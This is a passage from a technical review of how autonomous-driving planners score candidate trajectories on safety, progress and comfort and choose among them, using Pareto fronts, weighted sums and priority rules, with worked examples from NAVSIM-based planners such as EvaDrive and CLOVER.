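| Safety | (0.99 − 0.94) / 0.19 = 0.26 | (0.97 − 0.80) / 0.19 = 0.89 |
| Progress | (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 0.79 | (0.98 − 0.80) / 0.38 = 0.47 |
| Comfort | (0.98 − 0.85) / 0.38 = 0.34 | (0.95 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 0.92 |
| Sum | 1.39 | 2.29 |

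NSGA-II would keep A and D first, then C, then B. This order suits a search that should cover the whole range of trade-offs, but in a planner it favors the most timid and the most reckless candidates. In EvaDrive's pseudo-code, front members with a larger crowding distance are more likely to guide the next round of proposals. Followed literally, the pseudo-code would give the extremes all the probability because their distance is infinite, so an implementation has to cap the distance.

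Crowding distance works less well with three or more criteria. On a front with two criteria, sorting by one gives the reverse order of sorting by the other, so a candidate has the same two neighbors in both lists. With three, its neighbors in each list can be different candidates, each close on that criterion but far on the others. A trajectory unlike any other can then get a low crowding distance. The example avoids this problem only because safety and comfort rank A to D in the same order.

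*Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) attributes the algorithm's sharp decline between two and three objectives to the way crowding distance treats each objective separately. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) proves that, on a deliberately simple test problem with at least three objectives, NSGA-II needs exponential time when its population is proportional to the size of the front. It needs only polynomial time with the paper's modified distance, as do two algorithms that differ from NSGA-II only in what they use instead of crowding distance. These proofs concern a search over many generations. The harm is probably milder for a planner that draws a few guides from one front, where some guides may be near-duplicates and some distinctive trajectories may be left out.

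### Pass-or-fail scores remove the cautious candidates

If safety and comfort are instead pass-or-fail, and only D fails them, then A, B, C, E and F all become (1, progress, 1), and D becomes (0, 0.98, 0). C makes the most progress of the five that pass, so it dominates the other four, and the front shrinks to C and D. A had the best safety score in the graded version, but now every trajectory that passes on safety scores 1, however wide its margin.

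D stays on the front because no other candidate is as fast, even though it fails both checks. Deb and colleagues address this by redefining dominance for problems with constraints, so that a solution that meets all constraints always beats one that violates any. If both checks count as constraints, only C survives.

The NAVSIM v1 scoring rules closely resemble this second version of the example, because only ego progress (EP) is graded. Of two trajectories that pass every check, the one with more progress dominates. A slower trajectory can stay on the front if every faster candidate fails at least one check. It can also stay if progress scores are tied, which happens when several candidates reach the cap of 1, or in stopped traffic, where NAVSIM ignores low progress. NAVSIM v2 adds more checks, but progress remains its only graded sub-score.

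The best of CLOVER's 64 candidates in each scene averages 99.4 PDMS. Failing any check lowers the score by at least 16.7 points, so the best candidate must pass every check in at least 96% of scenes. The 99.4 average also means that its mean EP must be at least 98.5 out of 100. In nearly every scene, then, the set contains a trajectory that passes every check and covers nearly all of the estimated safe distance. This trajectory dominates every passing candidate that makes less progress. It would often dominate the human driver's trajectory too, since human drivers average only 87.5 on EP.

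On average, about 35% of CLOVER's candidates, or almost 23 of 64, also tie with a perfect score. If a scene has at least one perfect candidate, the true Pareto front is exactly the set of perfect candidates. These may differ in speed or in how much room they leave other cars, but the sub-scores do not reflect those differences.

Deployed planners compute the front from predicted sub-scores, which can take intermediate values even where the labels can't. A reward model might give a slow candidate a 0.995 chance of avoiding a collision and a faster one 0.990, which is enough to keep the slow candidate on the front. Some of that difference may reflect real risk, because a faster car has less time to react if a hidden cyclist appears, and some is prediction error. Apart from the exceptions above, conservative candidates stay on the front only because the reward model's predictions are less confident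 for the faster ones. A model that predicted the simulator's labels perfectly would give both candidates a 1, and the slow one would drop off the front.

### How the front grows with the number of criteria

Each added criterion gives a candidate another chance to be better than its rivals at something. For graded scores that are independent of each other, the expected size of the front depends only on the number of candidates n and the number of criteria k. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give the standard result. In terms of the expected front size Eₖ(n), it is

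E₁(n) = 1, and Eₖ(n) = Σᵤ Eₖ₋₁(u) / u, with u running from 1 to n

If the candidates are sorted by the first criterion, best first, only those ahead of the candidate in place u can dominate it. It survives if it is on the Pareto front of the first u candidates under the other k − 1 criteria, which has probability Eₖ₋₁(u) / u. With two criteria, it needs the best second score so far, which has probability 1/u, so the expected number of survivors among 64 candidates is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/64 ≈ 4.7.

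For 64 candidates, the formula gives:

| Graded criteria | Expected front size | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 7% |
| 3 | 12.1 | 19% |
| 4 | 22.1 | 34% |
| 5 | 32.8 | 51% |
| 7 | 50.0 | 78% |

A common approximation, (ln n)ᵏ⁻¹ / (k − 1)!, is accurate only for very large sets. For 64 candidates, it gives 8.6 with three criteria and 12.5 with five, both well below the exact values.

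Jacobovic and Zuk also prove that, for continuous scores, as the number of candidates (n) and the number of criteria (k) grow, almost every candidate survives if k grows faster than ln n, and almost none does if k grows more slowly. For 64 candidates, ln n is about 4.2, so a planner with five graded criteria is already near the point where dominance removes few candidates.

Real sub-scores are correlated, which affects the size of the Pareto front. More candidates survive when criteria conflict, and if safety fell whenever progress rose, all 64 would survive. The front is smaller when criteria rise and fall together, as NC and TTC often do because a trajectory that collides has usually come too close first.

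Whether scores are graded or pass-or-fail matters even more. Suppose all five criteria are pass-or-fail and 90% of candidates pass each one independently. Jacobovic and Zuk show that, as the candidate set grows, the share that survives approaches the share that passes every criterion. Here that share is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or about 38 of 64 candidates, all of them tied.

If one of the five criteria is graded, as progress is in NAVSIM, it breaks ties between candidates with the same results on the other four checks. A candidate that fails some of those checks survives only if every faster candidate fails a check that the slower one passes. If each check fails independently 10% of the time, the expected number of survivors for each set of j failed checks is 0.1ʲ. Summing over all sets gives (1 + 0.1)⁴, or about 1.5 candidates. These are the fastest candidate that passes every check and, in some scenes,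 a faster one that fails at least one.

With five criteria, 38, 33 or 1.5 of 64 candidates can survive, depending on how many of the criteria are graded. Jiao and colleagues report an average front of 8.5 candidates for EvaDrive, which is between the two lower values.

### What prediction errors do to the front

Errors in predicted sub-scores can put a candidate on the front wrongly or remove one that belongs there. The first happens more easily because a single error can be enough, while a candidate drops off the front only if errors cancel all its leads over at least one rival. In the example, C dominates F but leads it on safety by only 0.01. If the reward model overrated F's safety by 0.02 and made no other mistake, no candidate would dominate F. For C to dominate B, errors would have to raise C's scores relative to B's by 0.03 on safety and 0.10 on comfort.

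When candidates truly differ, prediction errors tend to enlarge the Pareto front. Even if the predictions were pure noise, independent across five criteria, about 33 of 64 candidates would remain on the front, so a large front is not evidence of real trade-offs between the criteria.

The effect reverses when candidates truly tie. In a scene with 23 perfect candidates, which is close to CLOVER's average, all 23 belong on the true front. But if small independent errors separate their predicted scores on five criteria, the formula above predicts that only about 16 will remain, and the seven or so that drop out are random. If similar trajectories had similar errors, this number would change, but the choice would be just as arbitrary.

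Extreme prediction errors also affect the Pareto front more than they affect a weighted sum. The candidate with the highest predicted value on any criterion survives, so one badly overestimated safety score is enough to keep a dangerous trajectory. In a weighted sum, low values on other criteria could still outweigh that error.

Ang and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of prediction error. If every predicted sub-score is within δ of the true one, then no candidate on the predicted front has a rival that is truly better by more than 2δ on every criterion. This guarantee is weak for NAVSIM because a trajectory that passes the comfort test already has the maximum comfort score of 1, so no rival can be better on every criterion. The trajectory therefore meets the condition even if it leaves the road, and almost every candidate passes the comfort test. The guarantee also weakens as δ grows,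 and δ must cover the worst error in the set. If a reward model gives even one failing candidate a 0.9 chance of passing, δ is at least 0.9.

A planner could ignore small differences by rounding each predicted probability to pass or fail before computing the Pareto front. This would stop tiny errors from keeping candidates on the front, but it would also remove A and B, as in the pass-or-fail version of the example. The degree of rounding therefore affects how many cautious trajectories remain.

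### Why dominance only makes sense within one scene

All 64 candidates in a scene start from the same position in the same traffic, so the planner could have chosen any of them. If one candidate dominates another, the planner therefore had a better option available. This does not follow when the comparison includes moments from different scenes, because the planner could not have chosen between them.

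Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, make such a comparison with recordings of real automated vehicles in Washington, D.C. One dataset covers four urban intersections, where the vehicles made a series of left turns. The other covers half a kilometer of freeway, where 21 partially automated cars stayed in a single lane. They gave each recorded moment three scores between 0 and 1:

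- Safety measures collision risk from the distance and relative motion of nearby road users.
- Efficiency combines the gap to the vehicle ahead with how strongly the following vehicle amplifies the car's speed changes.
- Interaction rewards low jerk and gentle braking, so it is close to what planners call comfort.

Elayan and Kontar then pooled all moments and computed a single Pareto front. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were on it. These averaged 0.92 on safety, 0.94 on efficiency and 0.76 on interaction, compared with 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50 for the rest. They conclude that automated vehicles rarely do well on all three objectives at once.

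The percentage does not support that conclusion. A calm moment on the freeway can dominate a moment in a left turn across a busy intersection, but the freeway moment was never an option for the turning car. Elayan and Kontar rescaled each metric within its context, which makes the numbers more comparable but does not make one situation an alternative to another. A moment off the pooled front may still have been the best available option in its own scene.

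The share on the front also depends on how many moments are compared. If 43 moments are 0.23% of the total, there were about 18,700. For three independent random scores, the formula for Eₖ(n) gives an expected front of about 55 of these moments, or 0.29%, so the reported share is close to what scores unrelated to driving would produce. Among 64 moments, the same random scores would put 19% on the front.

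Elayan and Kontar acknowledge that the recordings cover few maneuvers. They also propose fitting a smooth surface to the 43 moments and using it as a reward for training driving models. This reward could penalize a well-driven left turn for falling short of good freeway driving. Judging the turn fairly would require comparing it with other trajectories simulated from the same starting point.

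## Choosing one trajectory: weights, worst-case rules and priority orders

A car can follow only one trajectory, so a planner that computes a Pareto front still needs a rule for choosing from it. Many rules use scalarization, which turns a reward vector into a single number. EvaDrive, the planner by Jiao and colleagues, avoids scalarization during its search but still selects one trajectory from its final set of candidates. The selection rule determines how much progress the car gives up for safety or comfort.

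### Weighted sums

The most common rule gives each criterion m a weight wₘ and follows the candidate with the highest total:

s(a) = Σₘ wₘ rₘ(a)

The table applies two weight vectors, in the order safety, progress, comfort, to the four candidates on the front in the earlier example.

| Candidate | Sub-scores | Sum with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | Sum with (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.910 | 0.754 |
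| B | 0.97, 0.80, 0.95 | **0.932** | 0.864 |
| C | 0.94, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.914 | **0.898** |
| D | 0.80, 0.98, 0.60 | 0.796 | 0.868 |

A weighted sum selects B when the weights favor safety and C when they favor progress. If all weights are positive, the selected trajectory is always on the Pareto front, because a dominated candidate has a lower sum than the one that dominates it.

Some trajectories are selected over a much wider range of weights than others. Suppose safety and comfort have the same weight and progress gets the rest. A is selected while the progress weight is below 0.11, B up to 0.39, C up to 0.71, and D above that. Nine evenly spaced progress weights from 0.1 to 0.9 would select A once, B twice, C four times and D twice. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) shows the same effect with paths that trade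 length against discomfort, where evenly spaced weights produce many similar paths. The paper's method instead adds weight vectors one at a time, each where the paths found so far fall furthest short of the optimal one.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

Some candidates on the Pareto front never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. For example, suppose three candidates have the following (safety, progress) scores: P (0.95, 0.50), Q (0.78, 0.68) and R (0.60, 0.95). None dominates another. Let w be the weight of safety and 1 − w the weight of progress.

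- Q beats P only if 0.18(1 − w) > 0.17w, which requires w below 0.51.
- Q beats R only if 0.18w > 0.27(1 − w), which requires w above 0.60.

No value of w meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects Q.

On a graph of safety against progress, Q lies below the straight line from P to R. At Q's safety score of 0.78, progress is 0.72 on the line and 0.68 for Q. Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex hull, the outer boundary formed by such lines.

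*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2024) gives an example in which a robot should take a short path but also keep its distance from two obstacles. Many of the available paths run between the obstacles, but the weighted sum finds only a few of the Pareto-optimal ones. More finely spaced weights do not help, because no weights would select the missing paths. A weighted sum may similarly miss Pareto-optimal trajectories when a car can either pass a parked truck or wait behind it.

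How much this matters depends on what the weights represent. If they exactly matched what passengers value, rejecting Q would be correct, since even at w = 0.5625, where P and R tie at 0.753, Q scores only 0.736. In practice, developers often adjust weights until the car drives the way they want, and no adjustment will produce a compromise like Q. Near w = 0.56, a tiny change in the weight can drop the safety score from 0.95 to 0.60.

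### The weighted maximum

Wilde and colleagues propose judging each trajectory by its worst criterion instead. Their rule uses costs, so let fₘ = 1 − rₘ be the amount by which a sub-score falls short of 1. The planner follows the trajectory with the lowest value of

c(a) = maxₘ wₘ fₘ(a) + ρ Σₘ fₘ(a)

where ρ is a very small number. With both weights set to 1, the largest shortfall is 0.50 for P, 0.32 for Q and 0.40 for R, so the planner follows Q.

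The second term breaks ties. If a fourth candidate matched Q on progress but scored 0.90 on safety, it would dominate Q, yet both would have the same largest shortfall of 0.32. The new candidate would then rank above Q because its shortfalls have a smaller sum.

Unlike a weighted sum, this rule can select any candidate on the front. To select a particular one, a developer can set each weight to 1 divided by that candidate's shortfall on the criterion. The candidate's weighted shortfalls then all equal 1, so a rival could get a lower maximum only by being better on every criterion, in which case the chosen candidate would not be on the front. The rule needs no more weights than a sum does. Wilde and colleagues show that the rule makes searching for the best path through a graph much harder, but a planner that has already scored 64 candidates only needs to compare 64 numbers.

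The worst-case rule ignores everything except the worst criterion, apart from the tie-break. With equal weights, it selects C from the earlier example even though B is safer, because C's largest shortfall is 0.15 (in comfort) and B's is 0.20 (in progress). Developers can correct this by giving safety a weight of 5, which selects B. Pass-or-fail scores make the problem worse because every failed check is a shortfall of 1, so under equal weights a failed comfort test counts as much as a collision.

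### The exchange rate between collisions and progress

A weight vector determines how much collision risk the planner will accept for a gain in another objective. If the safety sub-score is the predicted probability of avoiding a collision, the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) make one percentage point of collision risk equivalent to three points of progress. For a car that could safely cover 40 meters in four seconds, three points of progress are 1.2 meters, or 0.12 seconds of driving. Although these weights look cautious, the planner would accept an additional one-in-a-hundred chance of a crash to arrive about an eighth of a second sooner, a trade no sensible driver would make.

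*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that hand-designed reward functions can imply an undesired tolerance of risk and rank outcomes in ways that conflict with human judgment, according to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026).

Raising the safety weight causes a different problem, because it also amplifies errors in the safety predictions. Suppose developers decide that three points of progress justify at most a one-in-a-million increase in collision risk. The safety weight must then be 30,000 times the progress weight. An error of only 0.001 in a predicted collision probability would count 30 times as much as the difference between standing still and making full progress. Current reward models make much larger errors than that, so noise would determine most choices.

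### Products and sums of logarithms

Multiplying sub-scores, as PDMS does, gives a trajectory that is certain to fail on safety a score of 0, however much progress it makes. But a reward model rarely predicts exactly 0 or 1, and with values in between, more progress can still make up for a lower safety score.

Suppose one trajectory is certain to pass every check and covers 84% of the safe distance, which gives a PDMS of 0.933. A faster one covers 94% and would score 0.975 if it also passed every check. A planner that selects by predicted PDMS picks the faster one if its predicted NC is above 0.957, which means accepting a collision risk of up to 4.3% in exchange for 10 percentage points more progress. If predicted TTC falls along with NC, the limit is about 3%.

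Some planners add the logarithms of the sub-scores, which ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the sub-scores. Developers can also weight the logarithms, and each weight then acts as an exponent in the product, because λ log x = log(x^λ). This rule can select some candidates that a weighted sum of the raw sub-scores misses. For example, with exponents of 0.58 for safety and 0.42 for progress, Q scores higher than both P and R. However, the rule still misses some candidates on the Pareto front. If Q's scores were 0.74 and 0.65, it would remain on the front, but no choice of exponents would make it the top candidate.

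HAD, the planner by Yao and colleagues that learns separate preferences for each criterion, combines its predicted sub-scores as

0.5 log NC + 0.5 log DAC + 0.3 log DDC + 0.1 log TLC + 6 log(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + HC)

In HAD's formula, the exponent of the bracket is twelve times that of NC, whereas in EPDMS the two are equal. For a trajectory with an EP of 0.84 and otherwise perfect scores, about two points of additional progress make up for a fall in predicted NC from 1 to 0.9. Most of the protection against collisions comes from TTC, which is inside the bracket. If predicted TTC also falls to 0.9, about 12 points of progress are needed to compensate. HAD multiplies the result by 0.05 and adds it to a score for similarity to the human trajectory, weighted 0.6, and to the reinforcement learning outputs, weighted 0.01.

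A planner from September 2026, EMPlan, uses a similar formula. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, define its reward as

R = 0.1 log I + 0.5 log NC + 0.5 log DAC + 1.0 log[(5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12]

where I is the predicted similarity to human driving. They describe the four weights as a balance between driving style and safety, and they keep the first one small so that safety counts for more than resembling a human driver. "Style" in this formula therefore means human likeness, and no single weight makes the car more cautious or more aggressive. The exponents of 0.5 also make the formula more lenient toward collisions than PDMS. In the example with the two trajectories, the faster one would win with a predicted NC as low as 0.92.

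EMPlan scores 256 candidates and follows the one with the highest R, reaching 89.6 PDMS. It also uses R as a target in fine-tuning, so that training and selection optimize the same score. Fine-tuning toward the individual sub-scores instead gave 89.0. The developers set the weights by hand and report results for only one setting, so how the weights affect the car's driving is unknown.

### Priority orders and rulebooks

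Developers can also rank the criteria instead of deciding how much of one to trade for another. In the strictest version, called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, the planner compares candidates on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie.

Censi and colleagues introduced a more flexible version, the rulebook, in 2019. Each rule in a rulebook has a score for how badly a trajectory violates it. Some rules take priority over others, but a rulebook can leave some pairs unranked.

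Abouelazm and colleagues apply this idea to rewards and call the ranked criteria preordered objectives. Under their definition, option a dominates option b if a is better on some criterion that outranks every criterion on which b is better. If no criterion outranks another, this is ordinary Pareto dominance. If the criteria are ranked in a single order, it is the lexicographic rule. Adding priorities can therefore shrink a Pareto front step by step until only one candidate is left.

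### Why strict priority can stop the car

A lexicographic rule that ranks safety first selects A from the earlier example, because its safety score of 0.99 is higher than B's 0.97. The car gives up 20 points of progress for two points of safety. Predicted scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower-priority criteria would rarely affect the choice, and the candidate with the best predicted safety may be one that hardly moves. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that strict priority can favor a negligible gain in clearance over significant progress, and can even leave the car stationary.

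They address this by ignoring small differences. With a tolerance of 0.03 on safety, A and B count as equally safe, and B wins on progress. With a tolerance of 0.06, C is also safe enough, and it wins. The tolerance thus influences how cautiously the car drives, much as a weight would. But a tolerance allows the same loss of safety for a small gain in progress as for a large one, as long as both gains exceed the tolerance for progress.

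Tolerances can also make preferences circular. With a tolerance of 0.04, A beats C on safety, C beats B on progress, and B beats A on progress. Eliminating candidates one criterion at a time avoids this. C drops out on safety, then A on progress, leaving B.

Pr-IQN (Abouelazm and colleagues) eliminates options in this way. It is a reinforcement learning agent that chooses a target speed and a sideways offset, from which a conventional planner builds the trajectory. For each option and each criterion, a network predicts the full distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. The method measures how far each distribution falls short of an ideal one, which takes the best value that any option achieves at each quantile. Options whose shortfalls differ by no more than the tolerance count as equal. The criteria, from highest to lowest priority, are safety (no collisions and no leaving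 the road), risk (mainly clearance), lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent chooses at random among the options that remain after all five.

The tests took place at intersections without signals in CARLA, a driving simulator. The comparison agent, IQN, learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards.

| Traffic density | Success, IQN | Success, Pr-IQN | Collisions, IQN | Collisions, Pr-IQN |
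|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

Pr-IQN did not freeze, and in the densest traffic it completed 68.8% of the route on average, compared with 55.8% for IQN. An agent that predicted each criterion separately but averaged the predictions to choose an action succeeded in only 39.1% of runs at that density, so the rule for combining the criteria seems to matter more than having separate predictions. Pr-IQN's advantage over IQN is less certain in the lightest traffic, where it is about as large as the variation between IQN's own runs.

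Reducing the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 raised success in the densest traffic from 45.5% to 63.7%. Abouelazm and colleagues report no results for a tolerance of zero, so the claim that strict priority freezes the car rests on argument. The agent also crashes in a third of its runs, so it is far from ready for the road, and the results show only which rule works better under these conditions.

### RefineDrive: priority for passing, weights for the rest

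Another way to keep the car moving is to give absolute priority only to passing the safety checks. Once a trajectory passes, the rule weighs additional safety against progress. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses such a layered rule as the training reward for a planner built on a vision-language model. AMPT, a training method covered later, also puts feasibility first.

Let F be 1 if a trajectory has full marks on NC, DAC and TTC, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

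R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F)·S + 0.25·F·EP

S is a graded safety score between 0 and 1. It combines the smallest margins during the four seconds (distance to obstacles, time to collision and distance from the road edge) with how late the first violation, if any, occurs. Unsafe trajectories receive between 0 and 1 and safe ones between 2 and 2.75, so an unsafe trajectory can never rank above a safe one, however much progress it makes. If all trajectories in a scene are unsafe, S is still higher for those that fail later or by a smaller margin.

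The graded score also changes the ranking among safe trajectories. Suppose two trajectories pass every check, one with wide margins (S = 0.8, EP = 0.60) and one with narrow margins (S = 0.5, EP = 0.95). PDMS gives them 83.3 and 97.9, because only progress separates them. The layered reward gives them 2.55 and 2.49, so the cautious one ranks higher. This counteracts the effect of pass-or-fail scores, which remove such cautious candidates from the Pareto front. Among safe trajectories, the rule is an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 for margins and 0.25 for progress, so it again implies an exchange rate between the two, but that rate no longer applies to failed checks.

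Sun and colleagues compared this reward with plain PDMS, starting from the same trained planner:

| Training reward | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on PDMS increased the planner's progress but lowered NC and TTC. The layered reward, which gives safety priority, produced the same gain in progress without those losses. The differences are small, however. Half a point of NC corresponds to about 60 of the 12,000 test scenes, and with one result for each reward, chance may explain part of the gap. The layered reward also has no comfort term, which makes no difference in NAVSIM v1 but could matter to passengers.

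### Jitter between near-tied candidates

The planner applies its rule afresh at each moment. When several candidates have almost the same score, a slight change in the camera images can change which one comes first. A car might plan to pass a cyclist, then to wait behind, then to pass again. Each plan may be good, but switching between them is not. The extended comfort score (EC), which compares successive plans, captures this. The following results on navtest come from Yao and colleagues and, for CLOVER, from Ang and colleagues:

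| Planner | How it arrives at one trajectory | EC |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | | 90.1 |
| TransFuser | Outputs only one | 87.2 |
| HAD | Averages 50 candidates, weighted by score | 86.2 |
| DriveSuprim | Picks the highest score from a fixed vocabulary | 77.0 |
| CLOVER with a stabilizing reference | Picks from 64 candidates, with a penalty for distance from the reference | 75.5 |
| EvaDrive | Picks from the last of several rounds of candidates | 55.9 |
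| CLOVER without the reference | Picks the highest score from 64 candidates | 35.0 |

These planners differ in many other ways, but the pattern fits the explanation. A planner with a single output can't switch between candidates. Small changes in the scores shift HAD's average only slightly, but if some candidates pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average may run into it. EvaDrive randomly picks trajectories from the Pareto front to guide each new round, which may add to its jitter.

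More varied candidates make each switch larger. CLOVER's candidates are 5.2 meters apart on average, compared with 1.8 meters for DrivoR, the planner it is based on. On the first stage of navhard, the two planners have equal overall scores, but CLOVER scores 56.0 on EC and DrivoR 73.3. Candidates that tie at a perfect true score add to the problem, because there is no real difference in PDMS for the reward model to rank them by.

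CLOVER's stabilizing reference, called an anchor, is the output of a second planner with the same architecture, trained only to copy the human path. For each candidate, CLOVER takes the predicted score s, the typical distance d from the anchor in meters and the typical difference in heading h in radians (both as root mean squares). It then follows the candidate with the highest value of

2s − 0.20·(d / 5) − 0.50·(h / 0.35)

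One meter of distance from the anchor offsets 0.02 of predicted score. A candidate that matches the anchor and scores 0.97 therefore ranks above one that scores 0.98 but runs a meter to the side. A candidate farther from the anchor can still rank first if its score is clearly better.

The anchor more than doubles EC and raises EPDMS from 89.3 to 90.4, but the steadier plans are also slower, with progress falling from 92.4 to 86.9, slightly below the human drivers' 87.4. Ang and colleagues chose the formula's three weights using evaluation data, which may inflate the best setting's score. However, all 15 combinations they list reach at least 90.0 EPDMS, so the improvement does not depend on that setting.

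The anchor's formula does not include the car's previous plan, so it reduces jitter only indirectly. The anchor works because a planner trained to copy a single path changes its output less from one moment to the next. Ang and colleagues suggest that future reward models should include consistency in the score, either by taking earlier moments into account or by scoring sequences of plans.

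## EvaDrive: repeated proposing, scoring and Pareto selection

EvaDrive (Jiao et al., 2025) uses the Pareto front while it is still searching for a trajectory. It proposes a set of candidate trajectories, scores them, and builds a new set around members of the front. With two rounds and a small image network (ResNet34), it reaches 94.9 PDMS on navtest, just above the human drivers' 94.8. Pareto selection accounts for only a small part of that score, and EvaDrive still relies on weighted sums elsewhere.

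### Two rounds in one scene

Suppose a van is parked partly in the car's lane and another car is approaching. EvaDrive encodes the images from three cameras and the car's own motion, and its generator produces 64 candidate trajectories in two stages. The first stage is autoregressive: it builds each trajectory in time order, with each part depending on the parts before it. This stage determines the overall maneuver, such as braking, waiting and then passing the van. The second stage is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy trajectories into clean ones. It can adjust the whole path at once, for example to leave more room beside the van.

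Both stages help, but only in this order:

| Generator | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 83.1 |
| Autoregressive stage only | 85.6 |
| Diffusion stage only | 87.0 |
| Diffusion, then autoregressive | 85.9 |
| Autoregressive, then diffusion | 88.1 |

The reward model, a small network with one output per criterion, scores all 64 candidates. Those that wait behind the van might score high on safety and low on progress, and those that squeeze past before the other car arrives might get the opposite. The Pareto front can include both kinds. EvaDrive samples some trajectories from the front, encodes them, and uses them as starting points for 64 new candidates, which might include trajectories that wait less or pass with more room. The reward model scores the new candidates, and the planner picks the final trajectory from them.

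### The algorithm

For a scene s, K rounds and M guides per round, the procedure is:

1. In round 1, generate a candidate set 𝒜₁ from s. In each later round t, generate 𝒜ₜ from s and the guides of round t − 1.
2. Predict the reward vector r(a) of every candidate a in 𝒜ₜ.
3. Extract the Pareto front 𝒫ₜ by non-dominated sorting.
4. Sample M guides from 𝒫ₜ.
5. After round K, select the final trajectory from 𝒜ₖ, the last set.

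Jiao and colleagues use two rounds by default, so the Pareto front influences the plan only once, between the rounds. No third round uses the guides from the second.

EvaDrive must choose the final trajectory from the last set, even if an earlier set contained a better one. NSGA-II avoids losing better candidates this way by ranking parents and offspring together. EvaDrive could similarly add the first round's Pareto front to the final comparison, which would take almost no extra computation because the reward model has already scored those candidates.

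### How front members become guides

Jiao and colleagues describe the sampling in step 4 in two ways. In the main algorithm, every member of the front is equally likely to become a guide, while in the appendix, members with a larger crowding distance are more likely to be chosen.

The appendix version uses Gumbel-Softmax sampling. An ordinary random draw would block the training signal, because the choice jumps from one trajectory to another instead of changing smoothly. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the draw with a set of weights that add up to 1:

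yⱼ = exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((ℓₖ + gₖ) / τ)

Here ℓⱼ is proportional to the crowding distance of front member j, gⱼ is random noise, and τ is the temperature. When τ is small, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the guide is nearly identical to a single trajectory. The weights still vary smoothly with ℓ, so training can backpropagate through the choice of guides.

In the earlier example, B has a crowding distance of 1.39 and C has 2.29. If an implementation caps the infinite distances of A and D at 3 and sets ℓ equal to the distance, the chances of being chosen as a guide are 37% each for A and D, 18% for C and 7% for B. A and D, the most cautious and most aggressive candidates, would then supply about three quarters of the guides.

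However, with five criteria and eight or nine members on the front, most members probably rank first or last on at least one criterion. If the rankings were independent, about three quarters would. These members would all have the same capped distance, so in practice the appendix version may differ little from giving every member an equal chance.

The average crowding distances that Jiao and colleagues report, between 5.5 and 12.3, also show that their calculation differs from the standard one, in which a finite distance cannot exceed 5 when there are five criteria. They must have either given the end members some large value or not divided by each criterion's range.

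### Adversarial training

EvaDrive takes its training method from work on language models. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) trains a language model and a reward model in turns, against each other, to address the reward model becoming unreliable as training changes the answers it scores. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model learns to score reference answers from human annotators above the generated ones.

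In EvaDrive, trajectories replace the answers, expert driving replaces the reference answers, and the reward is a vector. Let θ stand for the generator's parameters and φ for the reward model's. For each criterion m, the game has the value

Vₘ(φ, θ) = E_gen[rₘ] − E_exp[rₘ]

where E_gen is the average predicted sub-score of generated trajectories and E_exp that of expert trajectories. The generator tries to raise the weighted total of these values, and the reward model tries to lower it:

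min over φ, max over θ: V_w(φ, θ) = Σₘ wₘ Vₘ(φ, θ)

Suppose the generated trajectories average 0.90 on safety, 0.92 on progress and 0.95 on comfort, and the expert trajectories average 0.99, 0.87 and 0.99. The differences, generated minus expert, are −0.09, +0.05 and −0.04, so with equal weights V_w is about −0.027. The generator can raise V_w by producing trajectories with higher predicted scores, while the reward model can lower it by scoring generated trajectories lower or expert ones higher.

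The generator's parameters move in the direction

∇V_w = Σₘ wₘ E_gen[∇ log π(a | s) · rₘ(s, a)]

where π(a | s) is the probability of trajectory a in scene s. Following ∇ log π(a | s) makes a more likely, so trajectories with high predicted scores gain probability at the expense of others.

The generator's full loss has three other terms. One rewards similarity to expert driving, another penalizes candidates that duplicate each other, and the third limits how far the generator moves from a reference version. The reward model also learns from true sub-scores. Jiao and colleagues use squared error for this in the main text and binary cross-entropy in the appendix.

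EvaDrive trains the generator for five epochs, then the reward model for five, and repeats this until it reaches 30 epochs. Alternating training was also essential for CLOVER.

When the generator drives better than the expert on some criterion, the adversarial loss can push the reward model to lower a correct score. In NAVSIM the expert is presumably the recorded human driver, whose EP averages 87.5, while the trajectories that EvaDrive selects average 93.9. The progress value of +0.05 in the example above may therefore be correct, even though the adversarial loss pushes the reward model to reduce it. The loss on true sub-scores counteracts this push. CLOVER avoids the conflict because its reward model learns only from the simulator's scores. The adversarial term may still help keep the reward model from overrating trajectories, but Jiao and colleagues' results tables do not report the reward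 model's accuracy with or without it.

### A reversed sign in the appendix

In the appendix, Jiao and colleagues write the adversarial part of the reward model's loss as

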